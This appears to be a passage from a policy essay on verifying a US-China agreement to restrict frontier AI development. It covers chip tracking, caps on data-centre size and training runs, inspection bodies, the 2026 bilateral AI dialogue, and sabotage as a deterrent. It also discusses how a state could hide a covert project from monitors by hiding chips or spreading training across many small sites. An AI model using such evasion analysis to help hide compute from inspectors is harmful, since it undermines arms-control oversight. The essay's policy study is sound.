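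The main objection is that millions of chips already exist, and they shorten the lead time as legal radars did under the ABM Treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. About 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would then remain unfound, ten times as many as the example project needs. In a passage that a reader of *Plan A* quotes, the group also estimates that if China started a year before a deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

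Known smuggling is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Such figures leave out smuggling that was never detected.

A cap on chips would also hold back lawful uses of AI, and it would make a hidden stock more valuable because lawful projects would have less compute to help them stay ahead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which aims to delay superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) until 2040. The plan would let lawful compute grow and limit research methods instead. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's objection that this growth would pile up "dry tinder", computers that their owners could quickly turn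 to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. By the logic of the ABM Treaty, Davidson has the better argument, since a large permitted stock makes a breakout faster.

Limits on the size of data centres would be easier to start with. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, discusses introducing such limits in stages. Governments might have to declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and sites with more than 10,000 within another thirty days. Intelligence services could then begin with the sites they can see. The draft compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. It also acknowledges that a staged approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

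A cheater could also link many small sites over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of sites, that technicians would have to visit each one, and that somebody would probably talk. But the number of sites depends heavily on how large each one is allowed to be. The example project would need three sites at a limit of 10,000 H100s each, 29 at 1,000, and about 1,800 at 16, the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring. MIRI's argument is therefore convincing only if the limit is very low or the run is much larger than the example.

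A very low limit would give inspectors far more data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range now looks too low, because China alone has more than 1,000 facilities averaging 24 megawatts.

A limit on training runs interferes least with ordinary business, but gives little lead time unless the agreement also limits speed. If it bans runs above *F* operations and data centres faster than *v* operations per second, one site that obeys the speed limit needs at least

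*F*/*v*

seconds to break the limit on training. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set *F* at 10²⁷. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would allow 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a violation would take about 3.2 years. Anthony Aguirre would allow 10²⁰, which cuts that to 116 days. Anyone who secretly combined several sites could go faster, and many of the best models already need far fewer than 10²⁷ operations.

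| What the agreement limits | First sign of a violation | Possible lead time | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | A new factory, or chips missing from a factory's output | Years, if few chips are hidden already | Millions of chips exist |
| Data-centre size | Construction, cooling plant or power supply | Months to about three years | A project can use many small sites |
| Training runs | A change in power use or network traffic | Days to months without a speed limit | The forbidden step comes last |

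Chip production is therefore the best place for the main restriction, but governments would still need rules on data centres to deal with the chips already in use.

### Who would decide whether there had been a violation?

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody in the model has to judge whether one is true. Real evidence would often be ambiguous, and some of it would come from spies or intercepted messages that a government would not want to reveal.

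*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a technical body made up of representatives from some member countries. To search property, files and computers, inspectors might need a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to. Koopmanschap and Barten list open questions, including who would run the system, what finding would trigger a response, and how members would settle disputes.

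Any such body would have to work much faster than the Standing Consultative Commission, which held two regular meetings a year. In the fast case, the project might finish its model after only one meeting. The agreement would need deadlines measured in days, and it could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. Other governments could then respond to the refusal without first proving what was in the building. But they could also abuse the rule by demanding access to a rival's most secret military sites and using the refusal as an excuse to leave the agreement.

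Plan A relies more on openness. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that each country would see all of the other's AI research, raise anything that worried it, and perhaps negotiate a ban. This could settle many arguments about declared research before they turned into accusations. It would not help with a covert project, because the project's staff would keep their research out of the shared record.

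### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two steps but calls the subject artificial intelligence. The difference in terms hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty that set limits would need one definition.

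The published statements mention no verification measures, such as inspections, declarations of data centres or exchange of technical data, and they set no limit that anyone could check. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings might help after an accident, but a government running a covert AI project would be very unlikely to report it.

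A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen that month and said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

### From consultation to sabotage

If a future agreement did contain limits, a government that suspected a violation could first ask about it privately, then request an inspection. If that failed, it could suspend its own obligations and resume AI development. In Gan's model, the threat of this last step deters cheating.

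Resuming development would be more useful than any response the Pentagon found to the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it would directly reduce the violator's gain. It would also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. In Gan's example, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country races alone and 40 per cent if the other races too. Racing too is still the better choice for a government that cares enough about strategic control, so the threat to resume is believable.

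In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to possible military strikes on data centres. They argue that this threat already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* likewise found that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months. Plan A would deliberately build on such a threat, and the AI Futures Project calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction".

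Sabotage is attractive because a prepared attack could stop a training run that would finish before diplomats had met. But the attacker has to know where the chips are. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* describes a model of how long military strikes could keep a country from training an AI system of a given size. The model estimates each country's compute and its distribution across sites partly from Epoch AI's data, which cover known clusters. An attacker could use such a list to strike a declared data centre, but not one it had failed to find. Even a successful strike would come too late if somebody had already copied the AI system's weights elsewhere.

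Sabotage also requires much stronger evidence than an inspection. Inspecting an innocent factory wastes a few days, but hitting one with a missile may provoke retaliation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a government under attack might not be able to tell a limited strike on a data centre from the start of a war. A cyberattack is less likely to cause that confusion, though it may also do less damage than the attacker expects.

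The threat could weaken the agreement even if nobody carried it out. A government that feared attack would have good reason to bury its data centres, split them up or leave them off the list it gave to inspectors. Monitors would then find it harder to tell a forbidden project from a lawful one hidden for fear of attack.
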